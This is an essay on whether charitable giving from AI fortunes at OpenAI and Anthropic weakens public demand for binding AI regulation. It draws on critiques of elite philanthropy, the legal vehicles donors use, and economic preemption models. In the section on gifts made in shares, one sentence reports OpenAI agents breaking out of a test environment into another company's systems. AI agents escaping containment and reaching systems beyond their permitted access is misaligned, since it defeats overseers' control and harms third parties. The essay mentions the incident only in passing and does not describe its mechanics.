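# Does philanthropy from AI fortunes weaken the demand for AI regulation?

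## The critique of elite philanthropy and what it claims

Elite philanthropy is large-scale giving by very rich people, usually through foundations that they or their families control. Public comment on it tends to be admiring, but some critics, mostly on the left, think that large gifts serve the donor's political interests. They argue that a foundation treats the symptoms of a problem while the donor earns gratitude, and that the pressure for laws or taxes that would burden the donor fades.

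The same suspicion now extends to AI fortunes, which come mainly from shares in AI companies. Some founders and employees of these companies give large sums to charity, including to groups that work on AI safety and AI law. If the critics are right, these donations should make voters, nonprofits and governments less inclined to demand binding regulation, meaning rules with legal force and penalties rather than pledges, standards or funds that a company can withdraw. But donations can also pay for campaigners, lawyers and researchers who demand such regulation. The critics developed their argument around poverty, schools and global health, before AI fortunes reached their present size, and several of its weak points are easier to see in those fields.

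### Peter Buffett's article

Peter Buffett, a composer and a son of the investor Warren Buffett, runs the NoVo Foundation with his wife Jennifer. In 2006 Warren began to give away nearly all of his wealth and added generously to three foundations, one for each of his children to run. He gave the three foundations $1 billion in 2012, ThinkAdvisor (2013) reported. Peter was therefore distributing money from a large fortune when the New York Times printed his complaint about big philanthropy, *The Charitable-Industrial Complex* (2013), in July 2013.

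The phrase in the headline does not appear in the text, but the argument makes clear enough that it means a large philanthropic sector that eases the guilt of the rich and leaves the causes of inequality in place. Buffett first criticizes what he calls philanthropic colonialism, in which donors who know little about a place bring in solutions that worked somewhere else. For example, handing out condoms in one brothel area raised the price of unprotected sex. He is more troubled by the meetings that his surname gets him into, where heads of state, investment managers and corporate leaders look for remedies to problems that people in the same room have caused. He calls the result "conscience laundering", by which a rich person feels better about having far more than anyone could need by "sprinkling a little around as an act of charity". He argues that the rich then sleep better, while others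 get "just enough to keep the pot from boiling over".

Buffett treats two processes as one there. The first happens in the donor's mind, and he had watched it at close quarters. The second happens among the people who receive the money, who he supposes would otherwise demand something larger. For the second he has little evidence beyond statistics on the size of the sector: the number of American nonprofits grew by 25 percent between 2001 and 2011, and Americans gave away about $316 billion in 2012. These figures are weak support, because philanthropy has hardly taken over ground from government. *On Peter Buffett's Op-Ed*, by Phil Buchanan (2013), who heads the Center for Effective Philanthropy, points out that giving has stood at roughly 2 percent of US GDP since about 1970, and that most of the money goes to purposes other than reducing inequality. However, a flat national total doesn't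 show what concentrated giving can do in one small field.

Buffett wanted foundations to treat their money as risk capital and spend it on ideas that would break up existing structures. His argument therefore allows that a gift can work against the interests of the donor's class. He did not want the rich to stop giving, and he said he was not calling for an end to capitalism.

### The older phrase

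Nonprofit Quarterly (2013) remarked within days of the article that organisers on the left had already used the term for at least a decade. The worry goes back to at least June 1963, when the civil rights organiser Ella Baker said she feared "this 'Foundation Complex'" because her movement was getting praise from places that worried her.

INCITE!, a US organisation of radical feminists of colour, did much to popularise the more common activist phrase, "non-profit industrial complex". It held a conference on the subject in 2004 and turned it into an anthology, *The Revolution Will Not Be Funded* (2007), which Duke University Press reissued in 2017. INCITE!'s *Beyond the Non-Profit Industrial Complex* defines the complex as a system of relationships between the state, the owning classes, foundations and nonprofits that results in the "surveillance, control, derailment, and everyday management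 of political movements".

INCITE! had learned this in 2004. In February the Ford Foundation, which had solicited a proposal from the group, offered it $100,000 towards its running costs. Relying on the offer, INCITE! committed to two big projects. On 30 July Ford withdrew the money, citing a statement the group had made in support of the Palestinian liberation struggle. Members soon raised the missing sum through house parties, T-shirt sales and phone calls to individuals. The episode shows a funder punishing a political position, but also a grantee keeping that position and finding the money elsewhere. A group with a larger payroll might not have managed it.

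In *The Political Logic of the Non-Profit Industrial Complex*, an essay in the anthology, Dylan Rodríguez pairs the term with "prison industrial complex" and argues that the two systems grew together from the 1970s. In his account, the state jailed or harassed radicals while foundations funded moderates, and each made the other's work easier. Groups came to depend more on good grant writers than on good organisers, until people struggled even to imagine a movement outside the grant system.

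This argument differs from Buffett's, despite the similar names. Buffett was concerned with donors and the poor, while INCITE! and Rodríguez were concerned with the organisations that might have mobilised the poor. The need to pay salaries can be enough to quiet an organisation, even if no one in it is content.

### Giridharadas, McGoey and Reich

Anand Giridharadas, a journalist and former McKinsey consultant, presented his version of the critique to the people it described in a 2015 speech at the Aspen Action Forum. In the speech, excerpted in the Heron Foundation's *Give More, But Also Take Less*, he described a consensus that one may urge the winners of the age to do more good but "never, ever tell them to do less harm". He compared corporate giving to medieval papal indulgences, saying that it lets the buyer get on the right side of justice cheaply and avoid closer scrutiny.

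His book *Winners Take All* followed in 2018. It adds a claim about ideas to Buffett's critique. He told CityLab (2018) that when people who helped cause a problem also lead the effort to fix it, they gain a veto over any solution that would threaten them, and "phony change" ends up "crowding out real change". He thinks donors range from the shrewd to the naive, and that they can do this harm without being cynical. His example of the shrewd is Goldman Sachs, where an email proposed pitching a charity programme to the press while stories about the bank's role in the mortgage crisis were coming out. He considers Mark Zuckerberg sincere, and more of a problem for it, because a sincere man can see regulators as holding up the liberation of humanity.

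Giridharadas came closest to a testable claim in an interview with Adam Lashinsky (2019), *An Insider Takes Aim at Corporate America's 'Elite Charade'*. He said that without the coverage of his good works, Zuckerberg "would have been busted by journalists and regulators, like, eight years ago". Giridharadas names the actors and the date, which most critics don't, but he doesn't point to a similar company whose founder gave little and met the regulators sooner. He also makes exceptions to his criticism. He speaks well of Bill Gates's work in African countries whose governments lack the capacity to act, and he told CityLab that he would like rich people to become "traitors to their class" by funding the labour movement or campaigns against offshore money.

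Linsey McGoey, a sociologist at the University of Essex, criticizes "philanthrocapitalism" in *No Such Thing As a Free Gift*, her 2015 book on the Gates Foundation. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review's notice of the book, Matthew Bishop and Michael Green had used the word approvingly to mean both charity that copies business methods and capitalism as a naturally charitable force. McGoey summarizes her case in *The Philanthropy Hustle* (Jacobin, 2015), using particular grants as examples. The foundation gave Mastercard $11 million for a "financial inclusion" laboratory in Nairobi. In 2013 it gave the World Health Organization more than $300 million, more than any other donor that year, including the US government. She quotes the writer Laurie Garrett as saying that the WHO announced few policies that foundation staff had not informally vetted.

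This way of influencing policy bypasses public opinion altogether. McGoey's argument about motive is weaker. The New Republic's reviewer found that she insinuates but does not prove that Bill or Melinda Gates seek financial gain from their giving, and that by the end she grants they are earnest. The point about the WHO still holds, because donors can vet a policy just as thoroughly whatever their motives.

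She also told Déplaude and Larchet (2017), in *What are Philanthropic Organizations Hiding?*, that Americans argued loudly about foundations early in the twentieth century, but that almost nobody does a hundred years later. Her own history, however, includes an episode that is awkward for the critique, in which large-scale giving provoked binding regulation of the givers. In the 1950s and 1960s, conservatives objected to what they saw as the left-wing influence of the Ford and Rockefeller foundations. Their campaign helped to bring about the Tax Reform Act of 1969, which required minimum payouts and public reporting of grants.

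Rob Reich, a political scientist at Stanford, asks whether anyone should hold this kind of power at all. In an essay for the Stanford Social Innovation Review, drawn from his book *Just Giving*, he calls big philanthropy an unaccountable, opaque form of power, directed by the donor and perpetual by default. Citizens who dislike what the Gates Foundation does with schools cannot vote it out, and it sells no products they could stop buying. They also help pay for philanthropy through tax subsidies for charitable gifts, which cost more than $50 billion in federal revenue in 2016.

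Reich's objection applies even when the gifts do good. An AI donor whose grants brought about a strict licensing law would have used the same unelected power as one whose grants blocked it. Evidence about how donations affect the demand for regulation therefore cannot settle his objection, and people who share it may dislike AI money on both sides of the debate.

### Five claims in one argument

Taken together, these writers make at least five claims about what a gift does. They tend to state several in one breath.

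1. *Giving satisfies the public.* People see someone dealing with the problem and stop asking the state to. This is Buffett's pot that never boils over. Giridharadas puts it more directly: philanthropy can "douse public anger", he told Lashinsky, and so prevent public action.
2. *Giving improves the donor's name.* Other people think better of the donor, whatever the donor feels. The usual term is reputation laundering, and the remark about Zuckerberg belongs here.
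3. *Giving eases the donor's conscience.* This is conscience laundering in Buffett's sense, and it can happen without anybody else knowing about the gift.
4. *Giving changes what grantees and experts say.* INCITE! makes this claim about movements. Reich adds that people who deal with foundations are usually asking for money or about to ask, so they have little reason to criticise.
5. *Giving buys goodwill from officials.* The Claremont Review of Books, a conservative journal, draws this out of Giridharadas: mostly Silicon Valley donors use philanthropy to buy protection from a powerful and possibly vindictive federal government.

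Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. Voters may admire a billionaire and still want his company strictly regulated. A think tank may drop a proposal that would annoy its main funder, though no voter has heard of either. An official may go easy on a generous company while the public is furious with it.

The claims also differ in how directly they bear on the law. An eased conscience is the least direct, because it matters politically only if an uneasy donor would have acted differently, such as by lobbying for tighter rules or slowing the business down. The fifth claim requires no change in public demand, only an official who is less willing to act on it. Proof of one claim is therefore poor evidence for another, yet much of the writing on the subject uses the many examples of the second or third claim to support the first, which has few of its own.

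### What defenders reply

A contributor to the University of Oxford's Practical Ethics blog gave the bluntest reply, within about a week of Buffett's article. The Gates Foundation had saved an estimated five million lives, the contributor argued, so for Buffett to be right, Gates would have to have made his money by doing the moral equivalent of causing that many deaths.

This is a strong answer to the charge that philanthropists do more harm than good. But Buffett's claim is about structure, and it could be true even if philanthropy saved five million lives. If the giving delayed a fairer system that was on its way, the lives lost to the delay should be counted against the five million. All five million are a gain if no such system was coming. The blogger is right that Buffett never says which reforms he has in mind, so nobody can calculate the net effect, and the blogger's reply doesn't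 calculate it either.

Peter Singer, the Princeton philosopher who helped to launch effective altruism, called the boiling-over argument extremely risky at the Council on Foreign Relations' *Good Philanthropy, Bad Philanthropy, and Their Role in International Development* (2013). He pointed to Communists in the 1930s who refused to work with Social Democrats because they thought reforms would delay the revolution. The revolution never came, and the divided left allowed the Nazis to take power. Singer took more seriously the worry that aid lets a government avoid duties it would otherwise perform. He responded with the example of a hospital that a charity called Nyaya Health built in a remote part of Nepal. The state had neglected the region for years, but it began to contribute money once the hospital was working.

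So the state might have done nothing, and a gift can even lead it to get involved. One hospital is weak evidence, and Singer chose the example, but it does show that gifts do not always replace state action. In the same discussion, an audience member mentioned research from Kenya and its neighbours which found that citizens thought better of their government where there were more aid organisations. Singer, who had not seen the research, took it as evidence against the idea that aid damages government. A follower of Giridharadas could reply that these citizens are crediting the state with work it did not do, which makes them the satisfied public that the first claim describes.

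A charity can do the state's job by building and running a hospital, but it cannot fine an AI company, a difference that neither man discusses. In place of regulation, a donor or company can offer only voluntary measures, meaning anything done for the public good without a legal requirement, such as a company testing its own models. If AI philanthropy weakens regulation, it must therefore do so by changing what people ask for or what officials are willing to grant.

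Reich himself supplies the most developed defence of foundations. His 2013 lead essay in Boston Review, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Rob Reich on philanthropy and what foundations are good for* (2013), makes two arguments. The pluralism argument is that foundations can weaken government orthodoxy by funding public goods that a majority would not choose. The discovery argument is that foundations can take risks over a longer period than companies or elected politicians, and so try out social policies that might fail. A successful experiment then becomes a candidate for the state to take over, as towns once took over the libraries that Andrew Carnegie built. On this view, private gifts should eventually lead to public programmes, the reverse of what Buffett feared.

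Critics challenged Reich on both pluralism and discovery. In Boston Review's *Democratize Pluralism and Discovery*, the political theorist Emma Saunders-Hastings wanted to spread the two functions more widely, for instance through public grants awarded by a jury or lottery. Reich answered in Boston Review's *Democratic Standards for Philanthropy* that politicians interfere with public grants, and cited a Senate vote to strip funding from political science. He admitted he was ambivalent about pluralism, which ordinary donors can also supply. He also wrote that he didn't know whether real foundations do the bold, long-range work that would justify their privileges.

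His defence has another gap when applied to AI. Unlike a foundation that tries out a new kind of preschool, one whose endowment consists of AI shares has a stake in the result of an experiment with AI licensing. Not having to answer to voters or customers doesn't remove that stake.

Still, one of Reich's questions is a useful check on the critics. Diane Ravitch, the education historian, had attacked the big foundations for pushing school reform together, and Reich asked whether she would have minded if they had been pushing the reforms she preferred. Paul Brest, another respondent, had defended this kind of spending outright in Boston Review's *Policy Advocates*, arguing that advocacy for policy change is a major way citizens use their rights of speech and assembly. Anyone who objects to AI money in politics only when it favours the other side is objecting to the policy, perhaps with good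 reason, rather than to philanthropy.

### What displacement means

Nearly every one of these exchanges depends on what would have happened without the philanthropy. For AI, *displacement* occurs if the donations lead people to demand binding regulation less, later or in weaker form than they otherwise would have. *Support* occurs if the donations lead people to demand it more, sooner or in stronger form.

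Trends in public demand for AI law can't show on their own whether donations weaken it. Demand could rise every year and still be lower than it would have been without the donations, and weak demand might have been even weaker without them. Donors' intentions don't answer the question either, because donors can displace regulation out of naivety or support it by accident while acting cynically.

"Without the donations" also needs to be defined, because the money would have been used in some other way, as a commenter on the Practical Ethics post noted. An AI fortune that never reached a charity might have stayed in shares, gone to the state in tax, or paid for lobbying against regulation. Even a useless gift counts as support if the money would otherwise have paid for lobbying, but a fairly useful gift may look poor if the money would otherwise have gone to tax.

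The demand itself comes in different strengths. From weak to strong, the main things people ask governments to require of AI companies are:

- *Disclosure.* Companies must publish what they know about their models' risks, or report it to an authority. They may still release what they like.
- *Mandatory testing.* Companies must check models for specified dangers, by a method they do not get to choose freely.
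- *Liability.* Companies must pay for harm that their systems cause, which makes carelessness expensive but leaves the decision to release with them.
- *Approval before release.* A regulator must agree before a model goes on the market, so the company has to make the case that it is safe.
- *Limits on development.* The law caps or forbids the building of certain systems, whatever the company can show about them.

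The order is rough. Unlimited liability could frighten a company more than a lenient approval process would. Stronger regulation also doesn't necessarily benefit the public more. An approval process that only the largest companies can afford may shut out their smaller rivals, which is a form of regulatory capture (regulation that serves the companies it regulates). But the list matters for the definition, because the same donation can strengthen the demand for one measure on it and weaken the demand for another. If a donor pays for a campaign that wins a disclosure law, and the campaign's staff would otherwise have spent those years asking for limits on development, the gift has supported the weaker demand and displaced the stronger one.

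## How AI wealth becomes charitable money

Most of the money that people with AI fortunes have promised to charity is still in shares. Before it can pay for malaria nets or a campaign for an AI law, the owner has to move the shares into a legal vehicle, someone has to sell them, and someone has to choose a grantee. Owners can change their minds along the way, and the choice of vehicle limits how much lobbying the money can fund. The biggest sums come from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude and was founded by former OpenAI employees in 2021.

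### The OpenAI Foundation

A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, already owns part of OpenAI. It received a 26 percent stake when OpenAI turned its business into a for-profit company in October 2025, after negotiations with two state attorneys general. The foundation can also appoint the company's board (Olson, 2026, *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*).

At the end of 2025, the Foundation's equity was worth about $140.2 billion and its rights to OpenAI shares another $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). That made the Foundation the largest charity in the United States by assets, ahead of the Gates Foundation. The stake has probably gained value since. Ruwitch (2026) reported for NPR that OpenAI valued itself at $852 billion in March 2026, and 26 percent of that is about $222 billion, less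 any dilution from new investors. Olson's October figure of $130 billion for the stake corresponds to a company value of only $500 billion.

The Foundation's grants in 2025 came to about $41 million, or 25 cents for every $1,000 it held at the end of the year. The comparison is a little unfair because the Foundation had held its stake for only two months, and its grantmaking has sped up since. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of a New York Times report, says the Foundation approved $1 billion in grants over the past eight months and paid out several hundred million. The approved grants are still only 0.6 percent of its $167 billion.

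### Anthropic's founders and staff

Anthropic's seven co-founders have each promised to give away 80 percent of their shares in the company. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, set out the pledge in a January 2026 essay, arguing that people who get rich from AI have a responsibility to deal with its economic consequences. According to *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026), the founders together hold about 1.69 billion shares. They could give through charities, private foundations or other vehicles, and have not settled on recipients or dates.

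The founders' pledges have no legal force. Anthropic called them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent in the documents for its stock market listing (Canelakes 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*, Fortune).

The listing made the promise much larger on paper. Anthropic priced 980 million shares at $83 each on 18 November 2026, raising a record $81.3 billion and valuing the company at about $1.5 trillion. The shares opened at $111.50 the next day and had fallen to $87.64 by 23 November. In March, when private investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* calculated that the founders' 80 percent would come to about $38 billion. By late October Sataua put it at $79 billion, and at the listing price it was $112 billion, although nobody had promised a larger percentage since March.

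The founders would keep control of Anthropic even if they gave their shares away. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a company, owned jointly by the founders, that holds one special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders. A founder can give away 98 percent of their ordinary shares and still help decide how the founders' company votes. The founders' control is limited because a separate body of trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic can elect most of the board.

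Staff have a stronger incentive to give. Anthropic matches the shares that employees pledge to charity, three for one for longer-serving staff and one for one for newer staff, and about half of employees take part. A longer-serving employee who pledges $1 million in shares therefore sends $4 million to charity. According to Canelakes, TechCrunch estimated that staff had pledged about $23 billion at a price of $95 a share, which would draw about $53 billion in matching shares. That implies an average match of about 2.3 to one.

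Other shareholders bear the cost of the match, because the new shares dilute theirs. Weinberg reported in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that Anthropic disclosed a large non-cash expense to prospective investors before the listing. The matching shares also carry no general voting rights, so a charity that kept them would profit from Anthropic's growth without a say in how the company treats regulators.

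Holders can sell or give away very little of this wealth yet. Most must wait up to 180 days after the listing to sell, and many employees cannot sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027. The founders may have to wait a year for most of theirs. Some staff got cash earlier, in February 2026, when Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion in shares.

### The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund

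In addition to the founders' and staff's personal giving, Anthropic has committed 5 percent of its stock to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to shareholders' approval (*Investing in the public benefit*, 18 October 2026). The board may add another 2 percent each time the company's value rises 50 percent above a set baseline. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the listing price of $83, so the next addition could come at $124.50.

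The Fund's legal form matters more than the size of its stake. It is a limited liability company (LLC) wholly owned by Anthropic, so it doesn't have to pay out anything, and Anthropic has announced no timetable. US law would require a private foundation to pay out roughly 5 percent of its assets each year, or about $3.5 billion on the Fund's holding. The Fund has 846.8 million shares, worth about $70 billion at the listing price. That is slightly less than 5 percent of the $1.5 trillion company, because Anthropic based the 5 percent on its June share count and has issued more shares since.

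Anthropic said it chose an LLC so it could switch between kinds of giving, such as large donations to nonprofits or direct payments to groups of people, for example workers who lose out to AI. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, said in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) that a charity could not make such payments to individuals. He called them a "gray area" because it is less clear how the public benefits. The company gets no tax deduction until the shares reach a public charity, which gives it some reason to pass them on. For now, Mittendorf regards the announcement as a statement of what the company intends to do later.

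Anthropic has also promised that none of the Fund's shares will pay for lobbying or political giving, in the US or abroad. The promise doesn't cover the company's other money, from which it gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. The Fund can still pay for research on AI law, or give to charities that do a little lobbying out of general income.

Smaller corporate gifts are further along. Canelakes lists $200 million for work on AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for a programme that places early-career workers in nonprofits to help them use AI, and $50 million for charities in the San Francisco Bay Area. The first $500,000 of the Bay Area money went to recipients including a food bank and a winter shelter.

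### What each legal vehicle allows

Private foundations and public charities both fall under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, but foundations face tighter rules. A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity. The donor takes the tax deduction when they pay in and can recommend grants at any time. A 501(c)(4) is a social welfare group, and a super PAC is a committee that spends money on elections.

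| Vehicle | Required yearly payout | What the public can see | Lobbying and elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private foundation | About 5% of assets | A yearly return that lists grants | No lobbying or campaigning, though it may give general funds to charities that lobby |
| Donor-advised fund | None for each account | The host charity's grants, but not which donor recommended them | No campaigning; grants go mostly to charities |
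| LLC | None | Very little | No limits from charity law; election law still applies |
| Public charity, 501(c)(3) | None | A yearly return, usually without donors' names | A limited amount of lobbying; no campaigning |
| Social welfare group, 501(c)(4) | None | A yearly return, usually without donors' names | Unlimited lobbying; some campaigning |
| Super PAC | None | Donors and spending | Unlimited election spending if independent of candidates; not a vehicle for lobbying |

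These tax rules should steer AI money toward research and public education more than toward lobbying. An employee who puts shares into a donor-advised fund gets a tax deduction, and the money can then pay for a study of how a licensing law might work. If the same employee wants to hire lobbyists to get the law passed, the natural recipient is a 501(c)(4), and gifts to those aren't deductible. The charitable money doesn't necessarily displace regulation, because legislators also use research, and some of these donors would have given nothing without the tax break.

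Donors can also combine these vehicles. A 501(c)(4) can give to a super PAC, and voters then see the group's name but often not the names of the people who funded it. Donor-advised funds can delay charitable spending, because a donor can honour a pledge in full, on paper, by putting money into an account that then makes no grants for years.

### How much may arrive each year

The best-known estimate comes from Nan Ransohoff, who runs public goods work at the payments company Stripe. In a May 2026 essay, she put the philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's staff at roughly $370 billion. If 10 percent were paid out each year, that would mean $37 billion in new annual giving. Alexander Berger, who heads the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, has since spoken of about $40 billion a year. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on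 a $36m grant* treats his figure as a restatement of Ransohoff's model by the organisation that may gain most from it. Berger says that amount would equal the yearly spending of four or five Gates Foundations, though it is well under a tenth of all American giving.

Her figure for the assets is still about right. At the $83 listing price, Anthropic's Fund, the staff pledges and the match are worth about $136 billion. The founders' pledge adds $112 billion, and the OpenAI Foundation's holdings at the end of 2025 add $167 billion, for a total of about $415 billion.

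The 10 percent payout rate is much less certain. It is twice the legal minimum for a private foundation, and most of these assets are held where no minimum applies. The OpenAI Foundation has recently paid out at a rate below 1 percent. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, expects AI donors to feel more urgency than earlier ones, but he told Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". David Callahan, the editor of Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that the very rich often give modestly at first because they are busy. At a payout of 1 percent, $415 billion would yield about $4 billion a year, which would have to fund global health, disease research and animal welfare as well as AI policy.

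### Who pays for AI safety work now

Even a small part of $4 billion would matter in AI safety, a field of nonprofits that study how advanced AI could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. An informal estimate from within the field puts donations to these groups at about $1.6 billion in 2026, including about $1.2 billion from Coefficient Giving. The Coefficient figure looks too high, because Coefficient is on track to give away $2 billion in 2026 across all its causes, according to TNW, and about half of that is a single allocation to global health charities. Unless the estimate counts promises for later years, Coefficient's AI safety grants must total less than $1 billion. Coefficient is still by far the largest donor, and in an October 2025 post it conceded that it provided a large share of the field's funding and asked for other funders to correct its blind spots.

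Coefficient was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its money comes overwhelmingly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. It has directed more than $8 billion since 2014, much of it following the principles of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where a donation does the most good. Coefficient also advises other donors, and invites those with more than $250,000 a year to join its funds. Anthropic employees who have little time and broadly share its outlook are obvious customers. Transformer, a publication that Coefficient mostly funds, names Longview Philanthropy and the Astralis Foundation among the other advisers that could handle such money.

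The Moskovitz fortune is older technology wealth rather than an AI fortune. The distinction is useful but imprecise, because Facebook's parent company, Meta, now builds AI models and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. According to Pollard, a spokesperson told the New York Times that the couple moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally. They have not disclosed which nonprofit, so outsiders cannot check whether it has sold the shares or what it plans to fund.

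Coefficient also has personal ties to Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Berger responds that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". He is right so far about the source of its money, since Coefficient was funding AI safety work before Anthropic existed.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a smaller funder, recommends grants worth tens of millions of dollars a year, mainly on behalf of Jaan Tallinn. Tallinn made his first fortune as a co-founder of Skype and led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. If he kept most of his shares, their rise in value may have turned an older fortune into an AI fortune without any change in the donor or the grantees.

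### When a gift consists of shares

If one of Anthropic's founders planned to spend their entire fortune on malaria nets, a law that halved the company's share price would also halve the number of nets they could buy. The founder would then have an unselfish reason to oppose the law, and that reason may be easier to defend than greed, in public or to themselves.

This incentive is even stronger with the Public Benefit Fund. If Anthropic's value rose by half, from $1.5 trillion to $2.25 trillion, and the board added the extra 2 percent, the Fund's share would more than double, from $75 billion (5 percent) to $157.5 billion (7 percent). The Fund does let the public share in Anthropic's growth, as the company says, but anyone who expects money from the Fund also does better if nothing slows Anthropic down.

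How much this works against regulation depends on the rule. A duty to publish test results would barely affect the share price. Limits on development could eliminate much of the profit investors expect, so shareholders have the most reason to resist them. A costly approval process might raise the share price, in which case charitable and commercial interests would both favour regulatory capture.

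However, a founder who had pledged nothing would own the same shares and would keep the whole gain if they rose in value. Founders therefore have the same reason to protect the share price with or without a pledge. The pledge gives charities that hope for grants a new interest in keeping that price high.

TNW also warns that as more of the philanthropic money for outside scrutiny of AI companies comes from AI shares, a crash would cut that funding just as the need for scrutiny grew. For example, after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in two outside organisations to investigate. One was Redwood Research, a nonprofit with a $36.6 million grant from Coefficient. TNW is right about the funding, although Coefficient's own money comes mostly from Facebook. Whether the need for scrutiny would grow depends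 on the cause of the crash. A disaster would make scrutiny more urgent, but if the shares fell because AI had turned out less capable than investors hoped, there would be less to scrutinise.

Selling donated shares early removes part of the problem, because a law that hurts Anthropic can't shrink a gift the charity already holds in cash. Donor-advised funds usually sell donated stock soon after they receive it. Private foundations face some legal pressure to do the same, because a foundation and its insiders together may generally hold no more than 20 percent of a company's voting stock. Diversifying is also prudent for a field that expects so much of its money to come from one company. But many Anthropic employees think the shares are still undervalued, and buyers had trouble finding sellers in early 2026. An employee who expects the price to double will see an early sale as giving up half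 the gift.

A sale doesn't address the donor's other interests or next year's gift, which may still be in shares. After giving away 80 percent, the founders would still own about $28 billion of Anthropic at the listing price and control most shareholder votes. By contrast, Moskovitz and Tuna no longer profit personally from the shares they transferred, but whichever nonprofit holds them can do more good if the price rises.

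### Money from outside the industry

Some funders of AI policy work, most prominently Humanity AI, have almost no such stake. Ten US foundations announced Humanity AI in October 2025 and committed $500 million over five years to steer AI towards the public interest. The MacArthur Foundation and the Omidyar Network lead the group, which also includes the Ford, Mellon and Packard foundations. It covers democracy, education, work, culture and security, and so addresses more of AI's everyday effects than most AI safety donors do.

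Most of these endowments come from older industries and hold a wide range of investments. Those are bound to include some AI companies and chipmakers, but a law that badly hurt one AI developer would barely affect the endowments' budgets. They could pay for a campaign to limit AI development without cutting their future grants.

Foundations outside the AI industry can offer groups that want the strictest AI laws money that does not depend on AI share prices, but not much of it. Humanity AI averages $100 million a year, while Anthropic's Fund would have to pay out more than 37 times as much if it were a private foundation. Foundations outside the industry also have political limits of their own. Ford, for example, withdrew INCITE!'s grant in 2004 over a political statement.

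## Whether voluntary good works reduce public demand for law

Buffett claims that giving keeps ordinary citizens' discontent in check, and critics of philanthropy have mostly assumed this is true. Economists and political scientists have tested a similar claim, though usually with companies that promise to pollute less rather than with people who give money away.

### The preemption model

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, treat politics as a market that citizens can enter. Citizens who want a law have to find each other, raise money and lobby. A company that fears the law can keep them out by voluntarily doing part of what the law would require, which makes them better off until a campaign is no longer worth the trouble. This differs from ordinary competition, where businesses normally keep a rival out of a market by making it less profitable to enter.

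In simple form, citizens campaign if:

*benefit of the law − benefit of the voluntary measure > cost of organising*

Suppose a law would be worth 10 to citizens and organising would cost them 4. If the company does nothing, they campaign. If it adopts a voluntary measure worth 6, the law would add only 4, which is no more than the cost of organising, so the campaign stops. If a donor then gives the campaigners a grant that cuts their cost to 2, the campaign restarts, because the law would still add 4.

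| Situation | What the law would add | Cost of organising | Do citizens campaign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company does nothing | 10 | 4 | Yes |
| The company adopts a measure worth 6 | 4 | 4 | No |
| A donor also funds the campaigners | 4 | 2 | Yes |
| The company raises its measure to 8 | 2 | 2 | No |
| The company does nothing about the problem but gives to a food bank | 10 | 4 | Yes |

Gifts to the public can weaken demand for a law by reducing the problem it would address, while gifts to campaigners can strengthen demand by covering some of the cost of campaigning for it. The owner of an AI fortune could easily make both kinds of gift in the same year.

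The company's response to the grant, in the fourth row, makes success harder to measure. Nobody then campaigns for a law, but because of the grant the public has a voluntary measure worth 8 instead of 6. Maxwell and his co-authors found some evidence of this kind of pressure. They used membership of conservation groups as a stand-in for the threat of regulation, and found that companies cut their releases of toxic chemicals as membership grew. Growing membership may, however, go along with other changes that push companies to clean up.

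Preemption doesn't obviously harm anyone. In the example, citizens end up with 6 whether they accept the voluntary measure or campaign for the law, because the law gives them 10 but they spend 4 on the campaign. Thomas Lyon, one of the three economists, argued in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (Regulation magazine, 2003) that the public is unlikely to lose, because activists can later use the resources they saved to ask for more.

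That works if the measure lasts and the activists stay active. A company can drop a voluntary measure at any time, perhaps after the campaigners have found other jobs. If citizens think there is an even chance that the company will drop a measure worth 6, they should value it at only 3. The law would then add 7, and they should campaign. By this logic, the public should see the Anthropic founders' "voluntary, revocable" pledges as a poor substitute for law, provided it knows they can be revoked.

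The food bank row is the most relevant to philanthropy. In the model, a gift reduces demand for a law only if it reduces the harm that the law is meant to prevent. Feeding people in San Francisco does not make an AI system safer, so it should not change demand for mandatory testing. Such a gift could affect demand only if the generosity itself made people trust the company more in general.

### Waiting for a company to act

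In the simple model everyone decides once. In Egorov and Harstad's *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (2015), a company, a regulator and a group of activists can act at any time, and the main loss comes from delay. Both the company and the regulator prefer self-restraint to public regulation, because regulation brings inspectors and paperwork. The regulator therefore waits if the company seems likely to restrain itself soon, but the company does so only if it thinks the regulator is about to step in. No predictable course of action suits them both, so each acts unpredictably, and the company restrains itself just often enough to make waiting worthwhile for the regulator.

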